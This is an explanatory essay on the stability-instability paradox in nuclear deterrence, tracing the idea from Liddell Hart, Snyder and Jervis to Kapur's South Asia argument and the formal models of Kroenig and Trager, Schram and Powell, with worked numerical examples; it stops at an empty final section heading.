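# The stability-instability paradox: does shared fear of catastrophe encourage smaller risks?

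## What is the stability-instability paradox?

The stability-instability paradox is the claim that smaller fights between rivals who can destroy each other become more likely as all-out war becomes less likely. It comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence, and most writing on it concerns nuclear-armed states.

Suppose two neighbouring states dispute a mountain valley. If neither has nuclear weapons, the state that wants the valley must consider that seizing it could start a general war and bring enemy tanks into its own capital. Now give each state a nuclear arsenal that the other cannot wipe out. General war is now too dangerous for either government to want, so the state that wants the valley may send in a few battalions, expecting only a small war. In that case, nuclear weapons have helped to cause a small war while preventing a large one. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional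 Conflict*, explains that "stability" refers to the likelihood of nuclear war and "instability" to the probability of conventional war, meaning war without nuclear weapons. The paradox is that steps to make nuclear war less likely would make conventional wars more frequent.

### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. A nuclear threat of this kind depends on having weapons left after the enemy has struck, and in the 1950s American planners were not sure that they would. A Soviet surprise attack might destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the core of the US nuclear force, on the ground. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) put this vulnerability at the centre of the American debate. *Revisiting Strategic Stability* (Kurita) describes the danger that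 followed. As a stopgap, the United States prepared to strike at the first sign of a Soviet attack, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union adopted a pre-emptive doctrine of its own. Each side had a reason to strike early because it feared that the other would.

The remedy was second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. When both sides have it, they are mutually vulnerable: each can inflict unbearable damage on the other, whoever strikes first. "Vulnerable" here describes their cities, since the weapons themselves are safe. Missile submarines that nobody can find therefore help to maintain mutual vulnerability, while a missile shield works against it by protecting cities, even though it sounds purely defensive.

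States that share a fear of catastrophe can still fight by other means. The threshold is the point at which the catastrophic response (in the nuclear case, the use of nuclear weapons) becomes likely. Lower-level conflict is violence or coercion short of all-out war. It includes covert action, proxy war (a state supports another party against a rival instead of openly using its own forces) and limited war, in which governments fight openly but restrict their aims, weapons or area of combat. The challenger is the side trying to change the status quo, and the defender is the side that wants to keep it.

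A defender facing a small attack struggles to make a nuclear threat believable, because launching nuclear weapons over a small piece of territory would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can instead take steps that could escalate to nuclear war without anyone choosing it, and leave the enemy to decide whether to go on. In this contest, called brinkmanship, each side raises the shared risk of disaster and waits for the other to give way. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 paper, formally models brinkmanship as a conventional war that can become nuclear by accident or inadvertence. A side's resolve in such a contest is the highest risk of catastrophe it will run in order to prevail.

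Schelling also championed mutual vulnerability, and the two ideas are in tension. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* compares his writing on arms control, which aimed to make nuclear war as unlikely as possible, with a memo he sent President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In the memo, Schelling advised that the purpose of any nuclear use was to raise the enemy's risk, and that destroying the target was incidental. Much of the argument over the paradox is about this same question of how much risk remains once both arsenals are secure.

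"Strategic stability" is the most slippery of these terms. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three usages, which the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner distinguished:

- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability);
- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a world or region in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

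None of them quite fits the paradox. If stability meant the absence of armed conflict, it would be contradictory to say that stability causes conflict. Crisis stability comes closer, but two states could both be unafraid of a surprise attack and still expect the side losing a conventional war to use nuclear weapons. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) uses a definition that does fit, in which strategic stability is a low perceived chance that a conventional conflict will become nuclear. The following sections use this definition. It refers to the perceived chance because a challenger acts on what it believes about the risk, which may be wrong.

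### From Liddell Hart to Jervis

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, writes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), a short history of the idea, that the first debates about the atomic bomb paid little attention to smaller wars. That changed with the hydrogen bomb. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that to the extent that the new weapon made full-scale war less likely, "it increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression."

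Sources disagree about when Liddell Hart made the point. Trager gives 1956. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, dates the sentence to 1954 and cites a page of Liddell Hart's *Deterrent or Defence*, published in 1960. According to *Former Weapons*, a 1960 review in The Spectator, that book reprints essays from 1952, 1954 and 1956, which probably explains the confusion. The 1954 date has better support, though Liddell Hart may well have repeated the point in 1956.

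Liddell Hart was arguing against the American strategy of massive retaliation, which the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954. It threatened a nuclear attack on the Soviet homeland in response to Soviet aggression, even if the Soviets had not used nuclear weapons. Liddell Hart thought this threat would deter very little. *The Legacy of Liddell Hart* (Reid, 2014) summarises the fear that large powers could exploit the nuclear stalemate by covertly sponsoring guerrilla wars or by presenting the West with a quick and bloodless fait accompli. He proposed larger conventional forces, and John F. Kennedy endorsed the book during the 1960 presidential campaign. Many strategists of the time shared this worry. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in an account of the American nuclear theorist Herman Kahn's ideas from the Khrushchev years, noted that even under a reliable balance of terror an aggressor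 could stage any number of "Munichs", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia without a fight.

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the idea its academic form. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he wrote that the Soviets probably saw "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity", even though there was some probability of retaliation. Almost everyone now cites his 1965 chapter, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", where he presented the idea as a point "often made in the strategic literature" and did not claim it as his own. The reasoning, as Kurita quotes it, is that if neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, they will be less inhibited about starting a conventional war and about the limited use of nuclear weapons. Later writers mostly leave out limited nuclear use and apply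 the paradox only to conflict below the nuclear threshold, which makes their version narrower than Snyder's.

Krepon notes that in the chapter, right after setting out the paradox, Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite." Krepon quotes the remark without the reasoning behind it. Kurita describes an opposing Cold War position, which the political scientist Charles Glaser called the punitive retaliation school. Its members accepted mutual vulnerability and held that even the slightest risk of an all-out nuclear war that neither side wanted would deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

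The two arguments can start from identical arsenals but differ on how a challenger treats a small chance of an enormous disaster. The paradox can operate if leaders treat that chance as zero, as Snyder in 1961 suspected the Soviets did for minor ventures, but not if the chance frightens them enough to hold back. Theory alone cannot show how leaders will react, and their reaction may differ between seizing a valley and invading a continent.

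Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, wrote the most quoted statement of the paradox in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that the more firmly the military balance rules out total nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it will be. The book already used "stability-instability paradox" as a heading, though Krepon could not find out who had coined the phrase. Krepon's main reservation, also published on Arms Control Wonk, was that Washington and Moscow perceived greater dangers as their nuclear competition accelerated, which made the "stability" half look doubtful for the rivalry that had inspired the theory. He still accepted the larger point that nuclear powers avoided major war with each other while their arsenals gave them leeway to provoke crises and fight proxy wars.

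### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the paradox may mean that acquiring nuclear weapons increases lower-level conflict, that larger arsenals increase it, or that more secure arsenals do. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

The claim about acquisition compares rivals before and after they get nuclear weapons. Krepon makes this comparison in his essay on South Asia when he notes that Pakistan's active support for militancy in Kashmir coincided with its acquisition of a covert nuclear capability. To test the claim more widely, researchers can count militarized interstate disputes within dyads (pairs of states). These disputes are recorded threats, displays or uses of force between states, up to and including war. It would count against the claim if disputes short of all-out war became no more common after both members of a pair had armed, relative to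 similar pairs that never did. The comparison with unarmed pairs is essential because states often seek nuclear weapons when they already expect trouble, so violence might have risen anyway. Kurita notes a related point from critics, that Pakistan was waging low-intensity conflict against India long before it had the bomb.

The claim about larger arsenals concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. In a version The Spectator attributed to Liddell Hart, as the weapons became more numerous and more horrifying, they would become less likely to be used, and a country using conventional arms or subversion "would not be deterred at all". But Liddell Hart also thought that the number of hydrogen bombs stopped mattering after a certain point. Together, these views imply that the effect levels off. It would count against the claim if two rivals well short of that point added large numbers of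 warheads over several years and fought no more at lower levels than they had before.

Trager states the claim in terms of security, saying that states feel safer about conventional war once they develop secure second-strike forces. Size and security can move in opposite directions. A state that shifts a fixed number of warheads from exposed airfields to submarines has a safer arsenal of the same size. One that adds accurate missiles with several warheads each has a larger arsenal and makes its rival's less secure. The claim fails if lower-level conflict stays flat or declines from the date when both sides' forces become able to survive an attack. That date can be at least roughly identified, because states buy particular weapons systems to make their forces survivable. Acton observed in 2013 that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, ballistic missile submarines or both.

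Krepon's own history of the US-Soviet rivalry places the worst crises, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, mostly in the first fifteen years or so, when monitoring was poor and neither side had learned the tacit rules. Krepon concludes that the paradox is most dangerous at the onset of a nuclear competition. But secure second-strike forces are hard to build at that stage, so the claim about security implies that the danger should grow later, as the arsenals become safer. Both can be true only if early insecurity produces large crises and later security produces small wars. That is possible, but it is an extra hypothesis, and one superpower rivalry is little evidence for it.

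### More conflict, or conflict in a different place

Even a proven rise in small wars would not show that rivals were fighting more overall. In his essay on South Asia, Krepon writes that nuclear deterrence "channeled" the superpower competition into "safer" pursuits, which suggests that existing hostility shifted into forms less likely to kill everyone.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons would fight two major wars and ten small clashes in half a century. With nuclear weapons, they fight no major wars. If they now have twelve small clashes, conflict has been displaced to the lower level and the total is unchanged. If they have twenty, conflict has increased. If they still have ten, the paradox is absent, but an observer who saw only the nuclear period would find small clashes without major wars and might well take this as confirmation of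 the paradox.

It also matters whether we count clashes or deaths. If each major war would have killed 50,000 people and each clash kills 200, then deaths fall from 102,000 to 4,000 even for the rivals with twenty clashes. A government deciding whether to welcome mutual vulnerability would care more about deaths than about the number of clashes, at least until it added in the chance, however small, that a clash ends in nuclear war.

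Two versions of the paradox explain why a challenger would feel freer to attack. In the low-risk version, lower-level aggression grows because escalation to catastrophe seems unlikely. In the high-risk version, which Kapur developed for South Asia, it grows because the defender fears escalation and holds back. Writers cite Snyder for both. *Ignore the Paradox*, an E-International Relations article that advises policymakers to give the theory little weight, credits Snyder with the idea that a challenger is confident the other side will refrain from a decisive response for fear of nuclear war. In the 1965 passage that Kurita quotes, Snyder instead emphasizes that both sides lose their inhibitions because neither can disarm the other.

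## How could safety from nuclear war make smaller attacks more likely?

In the low-risk version, nuclear retaliation over a small loss would be suicidal. Once the challenger's battalions hold the mountain valley, the defender has lost only the valley, and launching nuclear weapons would lose it the whole country. The challenger can work this out before attacking, so it does not believe the nuclear threat. It expects only a conventional war, which a strong challenger may be willing to fight.

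In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur traces this reasoning to the mid-1950s, when the United States was promising to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Washington might have accepted nuclear war to defend American territory, but it was unlikely to do so for France or Germany. NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western regions. A Soviet leader who discounted the nuclear threat could therefore have expected to win, though later analysts disputed the size of the Soviet advantage. Between 1958 and 1962, Nikita Khrushchev openly used the argument to threaten action against Berlin.

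The idea is still in use. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, a study that draws on conflicts from 2025, describes an "opportunistic space" for intense conventional fighting below the "strategic ceiling" that deterrence sets.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how small the risk of escalation has to be. The prize is worth 10 to the challenger, which is the stronger side and wins a conventional war 80% of the time. War costs each side 3, whoever wins, and a nuclear war costs each side 1,000. Assume that the defender is committed to fight for the prize, and let q be the chance that the war turns nuclear. The challenger's expected gain from attacking is then:

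8(1 − q) − 3 − 1,000q

The 8 is 80% of 10, and the challenger collects it only if the war stays conventional.

| Chance of escalation (q) | Challenger's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | +5 |
| 0.1% | about +4 |
| 0.5% | about 0 |
| 1% | about −5 |

In the low-risk version of the paradox, an attack that wasn't worthwhile becomes worthwhile if the challenger's estimate of the risk of nuclear war falls from 1% to 0.1%, even though the armies and the prize haven't changed.

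In the same table, the challenger breaks even when the chance of a war getting out of hand is about one in 200, so a 1% chance is already too dangerous. The defender can therefore deter this challenger without convincing it that retaliation is likely. This counts against the view that secure arsenals make small wars safe to start.

The break-even point depends on the stakes. It equals (pV − c) / (pV + N), where p is the challenger's chance of winning, V is the value of the prize, c is the harm from conventional war and N is the harm from nuclear war. Raising the value of the prize from 10 to 100 raises the tolerable risk to about 7%. If the prize is still worth 10 but the harm from nuclear war rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the tolerable risk falls to about 0.05%. So two leaders who agree on the odds could still reach opposite decisions because one of them cares more about the territory or expects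 nuclear war to be worse.

### Kroenig and Trager's model

The example takes the risk of escalation as given. Matthew Kroenig and Trager instead built a model in which the two governments' choices determine that risk. Their paper is an October 2015 draft marked not to be cited without permission, and no published version seems to exist. Readers can still check the logic themselves, because the proof is in an appendix.

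Two states divide something worth 1 in total. The order of moves is as follows:

1. Chance sets each side's cost of conventional war, and both sides see both costs.
2. State 1 decides whether to start a conventional war. If it declines, State 2 gets the same choice.
3. If either has started a war, both decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The winner of a war takes the whole prize. The model's results then depend almost entirely on b, the probability that a state wins a nuclear war if it strikes first. A b close to 1 means that the strike would destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons and the attacker would suffer little in return. If the rival has weapons that can survive, b is lower and the attacker can expect terrible damage. The expected value of striking first is b − N(1 − b), where N is the cost of nuclear war at its worst. Each state prefers striking first to both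 launching together, and prefers launching together to striking second.

Suppose State 1 could disarm State 2 almost completely. Once a conventional war is under way, State 1 has a reason to launch. State 2 expects this and would rather launch its weapons than lose them on the ground, even though it is the weaker nuclear power and dreads the war. State 1 expects that too, which gives it another reason to launch. Both governments foresee this, so neither starts the conventional war. If both arsenals are secure, neither side has a reason to launch, and a conventional war can stay conventional. A state unhappy enough with its share will then fight for more. In the formal model, the probability of conventional war never rises as either side's first-strike advantage grows, and over some range it falls.

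The probability of conventional war can stay the same until State 2's first strike is almost certain to succeed. In this example, State 1 has 40% of the prize and an 80% chance of winning a conventional war. Losses from nuclear war are 100 times the value of the prize, as in the earlier example, and each side's losses from conventional war are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the prize's full value. State 1 wants war whenever its losses would be below 40% of the prize's value, which happens 40% of the time. State 1's first strike has a 60% chance of success. If State 2's chance is 60%, 90% or even 98%, the probability of conventional war stays at 40%, because a 2% chance of complete disaster is enough to stop State 2 from launching. At 99%, the probability of conventional war drops to about 8%, and just above 99.2% it reaches zero.

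With a catastrophe on this scale, conventional war becomes possible abruptly in the model, when an arsenal goes from almost wholly destructible to modestly survivable. Adding more submarines after that has no further effect. Kroenig and Trager themselves note a similar plateau in the dissatisfied state's incentive to strike first. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that small wars keep becoming more common as arsenals grow larger or safer.

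The model also has a second equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), in which each side expects the other to launch as soon as anyone challenges the status quo, so neither side challenges it. Kroenig and Trager set this equilibrium aside partly because nuclear powers have fought many low-level conflicts. That is a sensible way to choose, but because they chose the equilibrium to fit the historical record, they can't count that fit as support for the model. The draft also contains a separate statistical test. The model is also limited because it makes nuclear weapons available only after a conventional war has begun. A state with a nearly perfect first strike therefore can't use it in peacetime, which is what American planners feared in the 1950s.

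The draft describes two settings in which the result can fail. In some models where states are unsure of each other's resolve or costs, a nuclear advantage makes its holder more aggressive, and both conventional and nuclear war become more likely. The result can also fail if nuclear war can break out by chance and becomes more probable as the fighting grows more severe. The stronger side may then hold back because of the danger, while a weaker one may be tempted to attack. Kroenig and Trager expect such cases to be exceptions. But Schelling thought brinkmanship was about escalation by chance, so the second is a large exception to leave for later work.

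Peter Schram's *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute in which fighting could accidentally start a nuclear war. A defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to try to seize a prize, and the defender either gives way or fights. Neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize, but every moment of fighting carries some chance of an accidental one. As that chance rises, the two sides fight under fewer combinations of stakes and costs. This agrees with the paradox, since safer arsenals and better control of them would lower the chance of an accident and so allow more conventional wars. However, some wars are avoided only because a frightened defender lets the challenger have the prize. Fewer wars may therefore mean more successful seizures, especially when neither side values the prize much.

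### Can a challenger count on keeping control?

The best-known objection to the low-risk version comes from Jervis, who helped formulate the paradox. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), he granted that a threat of all-out war over a limited provocation seems obviously not credible, but he thought this would settle the matter only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other". Most statesmen know that once violence starts, nobody can be sure where it will end. A defender can therefore sanely answer a small attack with a small response, and the challenger will fear what might follow.

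His example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow managed it with extreme care, yet both still feared that it could end in nuclear war. The shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. A local Soviet officer had ordered the attack against Moscow's wishes. The crisis is good evidence that control can slip and that leaders worry about it, but weaker evidence about small attacks, because the stakes in Cuba were enormous and both governments were already thinking about nuclear war.

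Jervis had also argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that speed matters. A long conventional war does its damage slowly, so a government that finds its losses unbearable can open negotiations before the worst happens. Nuclear war could destroy both countries in days or hours, so a challenger can't plan to start one and stop if the losses grow too large.

This objection is stronger than it may first seem, because Jervis's kind of risk comes from accidents, misread orders and local commanders, and making missiles harder to destroy doesn't remove it. Suppose that, in the worked example, vulnerable arsenals add a 1% chance that somebody launches in a hurry, and the confusion of war adds another 0.6%. Secure arsenals remove the first risk, so the total falls from 1.6% to 0.6%. That is much safer, but it is still above the break-even point, so the challenger doesn't attack.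 If the confusion of war adds only 0.2%, securing the arsenals brings the total below the break-even point, and the challenger is no longer deterred.

The usual reply is that a small perceived risk may still be worth taking. Kapur accepts in a footnote to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that a state determined to change the status quo might attack despite a substantial likelihood of nuclear war. In the example, a challenger facing a 0.1% risk still expects a net gain of about 4. The paradox is also a comparative claim that attacks become more likely as the danger falls, which can be true even if the danger never reaches zero.

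I think the reply succeeds, within limits. Jervis's objection refutes the strong form of the low-risk version, in which secure arsenals make small attacks safe, but not a modest form, in which they make some small attacks safe enough for some challengers. How many attacks are safe enough depends on a probability that Jervis himself called significant but impossible to quantify. No leader could tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, yet the result in the example depends on that difference.

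Jervis's side of the argument has held up fairly well among specialists. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of books critical of the view that nuclear weapons revolutionized world politics, finds that even these books reinforce the idea that the risk of inadvertent escalation discourages war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) instead treats "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship" as two of four models of a nuclear crisis, each applicable in different circumstances. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a challenger much, because the challenger has to guess beforehand which kind of crisis it is about to start.

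### What the low-risk version assumes

For secure arsenals to produce more small attacks by this route, several things have to be true at once:

- **Both governments know that both arsenals are secure.** Snyder made this a condition in 1965. If one side merely suspects that the other could disarm it, the pressure to launch early comes back.
- **The prize matters much less to the defender than survival.** A government about to lose the whole country has less reason to hold back.
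- **The challenger can profit from a conventional war.** With the numbers above, it must win more than 30% of the time for an attack to pay even at zero nuclear risk. A weak challenger would need some other reason for confidence.
- **Nuclear weapons were holding the challenger back before.** Kurita points out that Snyder expected secure arsenals to return the conventional contest to "something approaching its pre-nuclear dimensions". The West feared this because it had once been able to threaten nuclear retaliation without suffering the same in return. Where no such threat had ever restrained the challenger, secure arsenals would set nothing free.
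- **The challenger can win while holding itself back.** *Threading the Needle* (2025) stresses that staying under the other side's escalation thresholds makes military success harder, and that defenders can adopt nuclear postures that tighten those thresholds (NATO did something similar in the Cold War). If restraint cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, its gain at zero risk falls from 5 to 3 and the break-even risk from about 0.5% to 0.3%.
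- **Leaders weigh small chances of disaster roughly as the formula does.** One who won't accept any chance of national destruction will stay at home at 0.1%. One who rounds small chances down to zero will attack at 1%.

The example also treats the challenger's strength and the risk of escalation as separate, which is disputed. Kurita argues that the greater the challenger's superiority, the more likely the defender is to see nuclear escalation as a rational way to avoid total defeat. If so, the paradox partly limits itself, because a stronger challenger also faces a higher nuclear risk. In the example, raising the challenger's chance of winning from 80% to 95% adds 1.5 to its expected gain, but a rise of only 0.15 percentage points in the nuclear risk cancels that increase. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, a 2015 paper by Robert Powell, models a similar trade-off between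 power and risk. In that model, using more conventional force always raises the danger, so states use less of it when the nuclear balance is unstable.

*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* reaches the opposite conclusion, that overwhelming force is the safer choice if accidents are the main danger. Longer wars allow more time for accidents, and evenly matched armies fight the longest. The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))), where n is the rate of nuclear accidents, α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means, and p is one side's chance of winning. With values that give evenly matched armies a 0.5% chance of a nuclear exchange, the chance falls to about 0.3% when one side wins 80% of the time and about 0.1% when it wins 95% of the time. Schram sees the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 as an example, since Moscow sent in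 30,000 troops, who won within eight days, before a confrontation with the West could develop. Kurita considers a losing government's deliberate decision, whereas Schram considers accidents. A real war would carry both dangers, so a strong challenger that attacked quickly to avoid accidents could make a desperate decision by the defender more likely.

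## Can the fear of escalation embolden an attacker instead?

So far, the challenger has been the stronger side. Suppose instead that it has the smaller army but still wants the mountain valley. If the war is sure to stay conventional, the defender can respond to the seizure with its whole army and take back much more than it lost. A weak challenger therefore does better if the defender is afraid that responding would lead to escalation.

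In the high-risk version of the paradox, the fear of escalation emboldens an attacker. Kapur developed this version in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* after noticing that specialists on South Asia agreed the paradox explained the region's violence but gave incompatible accounts of how. Šumit Ganguly attributed its effects to a "fear of nuclear escalation", while Kenneth Waltz thought states could fight at low levels because they could not fight at high ones. Kapur reserves the name "stability/instability paradox" for Waltz's account and argues that Ganguly's fits South Asia better.

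### Kapur's argument

Kapur divides conventional conflict into two levels. In full-scale conflict, regular armies cross a recognised border on a scale that could bring catastrophic defeat. Limited conflict involves guerrillas or proxies, or regular troops who do not cross the border on that scale. The argument requires the nuclear risk to be low in a limited conflict and serious in a full-scale one. A weak challenger can then seize something small without much fear of immediate nuclear war. The defender could reverse the seizure with a full-scale offensive, but the challenger might use nuclear weapons if it faced catastrophic defeat. The defender foresees this and settles for a smaller response, or none.

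The weak side's nuclear threat is believable here because the whole country would be at stake, not just a valley. Once the challenger holds the valley, it can stay where it is, and the defender has to decide whether to take the next step towards catastrophe. Kapur uses Schelling's phrase for the defender's position, the "last clear chance" to avert disaster.

Nuclear danger also gives other governments a reason to mediate in a border fight they would otherwise ignore, and a weak state may hope to gain more through mediation than it could win alone. It could attack for this reason even if the defender isn't frightened. So when a weak state attacks despite nuclear danger, the attack doesn't by itself show that it expected the defender to hold back.

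Kapur supports the theory with interviews of Pakistani and Indian officials. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that a leader's description of nuclear weapons as a deterrent does not show that they made the country bolder. The objection is sound, so the theory needs evidence about why attacks began as well as why the defender held back.

In this argument, a "weak" state is one that can seize ground quickly but can expect to lose a long war. At the start of a war, Pakistan could match or even slightly outnumber the Indian forces near the border. By the estimates Kapur uses, India could field about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks and 28 against 21 after six, enough for a decisive victory over several months. A state too weak to seize any ground would gain much less from the defender's fear.

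In Cold War Europe, NATO expected the Soviet Union, the stronger side, to challenge the borders, so the United States tried to make a Soviet attack more likely to end in nuclear war. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire and deployed tactical nuclear weapons that NATO would have had to use or see attacked. It also planned limited nuclear strikes, which a president might be more willing to order than an all-out attack. For South Asia, Kapur recommends making escalation less likely through arms control and confidence-building measures, because the weaker side relies on the fear of escalation to protect it when it attacks. The two versions of the paradox thus lead to opposite policies, and a government that applied the wrong one could encourage the attacks it was trying to prevent.

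Kapur also argues that the danger can be too high to embolden an attacker. If even a limited attack were likely to bring immediate nuclear war, the weak side would not attack either. The risk of nuclear war has to be high enough in a full-scale war to frighten the defender, but low enough in a limited attack not to frighten the challenger.

### The worked example with a weak challenger

In a variation on the earlier invented example, the challenger wins only 20% of the time, and the defender may let it keep the prize without a fight. The prize is still worth 10 units to each side. Conventional war still does 3 units of damage to each side, and nuclear war still does 1,000.

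Let q be the chance that a full war turns nuclear. The defender expects 8(1 − q) − 3 − 1,000q from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it fights if q is below about 0.5% and yields if q is higher. If the defender fights, the challenger expects 2(1 − q) − 3 − 1,000q, which is −1 when q is 0 and falls as q rises. If the defender yields, the challenger gains 10.

The seizure also has some chance, r, of setting off a nuclear war before the defender decides what to do. The attacker stands to gain 10 or lose 1,000, so the seizure is worthwhile only if r is below about 1%. In the table, r is set to a tenth of q.

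| Chance that a full war turns nuclear (q) | Defender's choice | Challenger's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fights | −1 |
| 0.1% | Fights | about −2 |
| 0.4% | Fights | about −5 |
| 1% | Yields | about +9 |
| 5% | Yields | about +5 |
| 12% | Yields | about −2 |

If the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the strong challenger in the earlier example starts attacking, while the weak challenger in this one stops attacking. Kapur's upper limit appears when q is about 10%, where the risk from the seizure itself reaches 1%.

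That upper limit depends on the gap between the danger of the opening move and that of a full war. If the two were equal, the weak challenger would gain only when the risk was between about 0.5% and 1%. Jervis objected to the low-risk version on the grounds that nobody can guarantee that violence at one level won't spread to the next, and his objection therefore applies here too. Kapur partly agrees, writing that Pakistan's policy assumed enough stability that a limited attack would not immediately trigger nuclear war.

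The reversal also depends on the defender's freedom to decline a fight:

| | Defender must fight | Defender may yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong challenger** | Attacks if q is below about 0.5% | Attacks at any q, if r is below about 1% |
| **Weak challenger** | Never attacks | Attacks if q is above about 0.5% and r is below about 1% |

Even without nuclear weapons, a strong challenger gets the prize from a defender that can yield, because that defender would expect to lose 1 in a purely conventional war. Nuclear danger leads to new attacks only when the challenger is weak and the defender can yield. A defender that could commit itself to fight would stop the weak challenger, but it might then have to fight a war it would rather avoid.

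Kroenig and Trager reached the opposite result because, in their main model, a state can start a war but can't seize something and leave its rival to choose between fighting and giving way. They mention a variant in which a satisfied state makes concessions to a dissatisfied one to avoid a very destructive nuclear war. They treat this as consistent with the paradox because greater danger leads to fewer wars. But the dissatisfied state also gets something it wanted because its rival is afraid, which is close to what Kapur describes.

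A defender may also care about more than the valley. If it expects one concession to invite others, it might put the stakes at 100, in which case it would fight at any risk below about 7%. The challenger would then need the risk from a full war to be above that 7% and the risk from its own first move to be below 1%. That is possible but leaves the challenger much less room for error.

Most defenders can also fight back without starting a full war. Suppose each side loses 1 in a fight confined to the valley, the defender has an even chance of recovering the valley, and the nuclear risk is 0.1%. The defender expects to gain about 3, so it prefers the local fight to yielding. It also prefers the local fight to a full war once q passes about 0.2%. The challenger also expects to gain about 3, before counting the risk in its opening move. It still attacks, but it gains much less than the 10 it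 would get if the defender yielded. India's response in 1999, when it fought hard on its own side of the dividing line in Kashmir, was much closer to a local fight than to yielding.

### Powell's trade-off between force and risk

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell lets the challenger choose how large an attack to make. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning if the conflict stays conventional, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The defender then decides whether to respond in a way that raises the risk further. *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025) writes the challenger's choice in this model as p, its chance of winning a conventional conflict, and the defender's choice as r(p), the chance that the conflict turns nuclear.

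A simplified calculation with invented numbers, which leaves out the defender's move, shows how the trade-off affects the size of an attack. Let p be the challenger's chance of winning and kp² the risk of nuclear war, where a higher k means that the risk rises more sharply with force. If victory is worth 10, nuclear war means a loss of 1,000, and we ignore losses from conventional war, the challenger's expected gain is roughly 10p − 1,000kp². Suppose its whole army would have an 80% chance of winning. When k is 0.005, the challenger does best by using the whole army, with a nuclear risk of 0.32% and an expected gain of nearly 5. When k is 0.02, the same attack has a nuclear risk of 1.28% and an expected loss of about 5. The challenger then does best with a smaller force that has a 25% chance of winning, a nuclear risk of about 0.13%, and an expected gain of a little over 1.

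The greater danger has led the attacker to choose a small attack over a large one. Powell's model shows the same pattern. When extra force adds more nuclear risk, which Powell treats as a less stable nuclear balance, major conflict becomes rarer and limited conflict becomes more common. One of the paper's main results is that the challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve.

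For a weak challenger, Powell's explanation resembles Kapur's. In passages that Bailo and Goldsmith quote, Powell argues that nuclear instability deters India from using its conventional superiority, which enables Pakistan to pursue low-level conflict. Without nuclear risk, a strong defender could defeat a weak challenger, no matter how determined the challenger was. Powell concludes that a weak state has an incentive to acquire nuclear weapons because they can turn a contest of strength into one of resolve.

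Powell presents the finding about major and limited conflict as a formal version of the stability-instability paradox. But Snyder and Jervis expected a more stable nuclear balance to bring more fighting at lower levels, whereas in Powell's model a less stable balance brings more small conflicts. All three agree that large conventional wars become rarer as the nuclear danger rises. Part of the confusion arises because Snyder used "lower" for everything below all-out nuclear war, while Powell distinguishes a limited border war from a major conventional offensive.

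Bailo and Goldsmith list Powell's paper among the research that appears to support the paradox. That is fair if the paradox means that acquiring nuclear weapons increases lower-level conflict. Two states without nuclear weapons face no nuclear risk, so when both acquire them, the risk rises from zero and a weak challenger gains some protection. But if the paradox means that more secure arsenals increase lower-level conflict, Powell's result counts against it, at least where better security makes escalation less likely.

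The defender's job is easier in the model than it would be in practice. According to the appendix to Schram's article, Powell's defender can raise or lower the nuclear risk publicly and believably without changing who would win a conventional war. The closest real equivalent is probably a change in nuclear alert levels, but a government could claim to have put its weapons on a hair trigger without doing so. Stationing troops in West Berlin was more convincing, but those troops would also have affected the fighting. A weak challenger has a similar problem because it has an incentive to exaggerate the danger of full retaliation. Indian officials later told Kapur that they had come to see Pakistan's warnings largely as bluff.

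*Threading the Needle* starts from the same trade-off but argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if it has a credible prospect of limited conventional success. Earlier theories often treated conventional forces in a nuclear crisis as trip wires, useful mainly for the risk of escalation they created. If a limited attack can achieve its aim because it works militarily, we can infer little from its success about whether the defender feared nuclear war.

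### Long wars and fast ones

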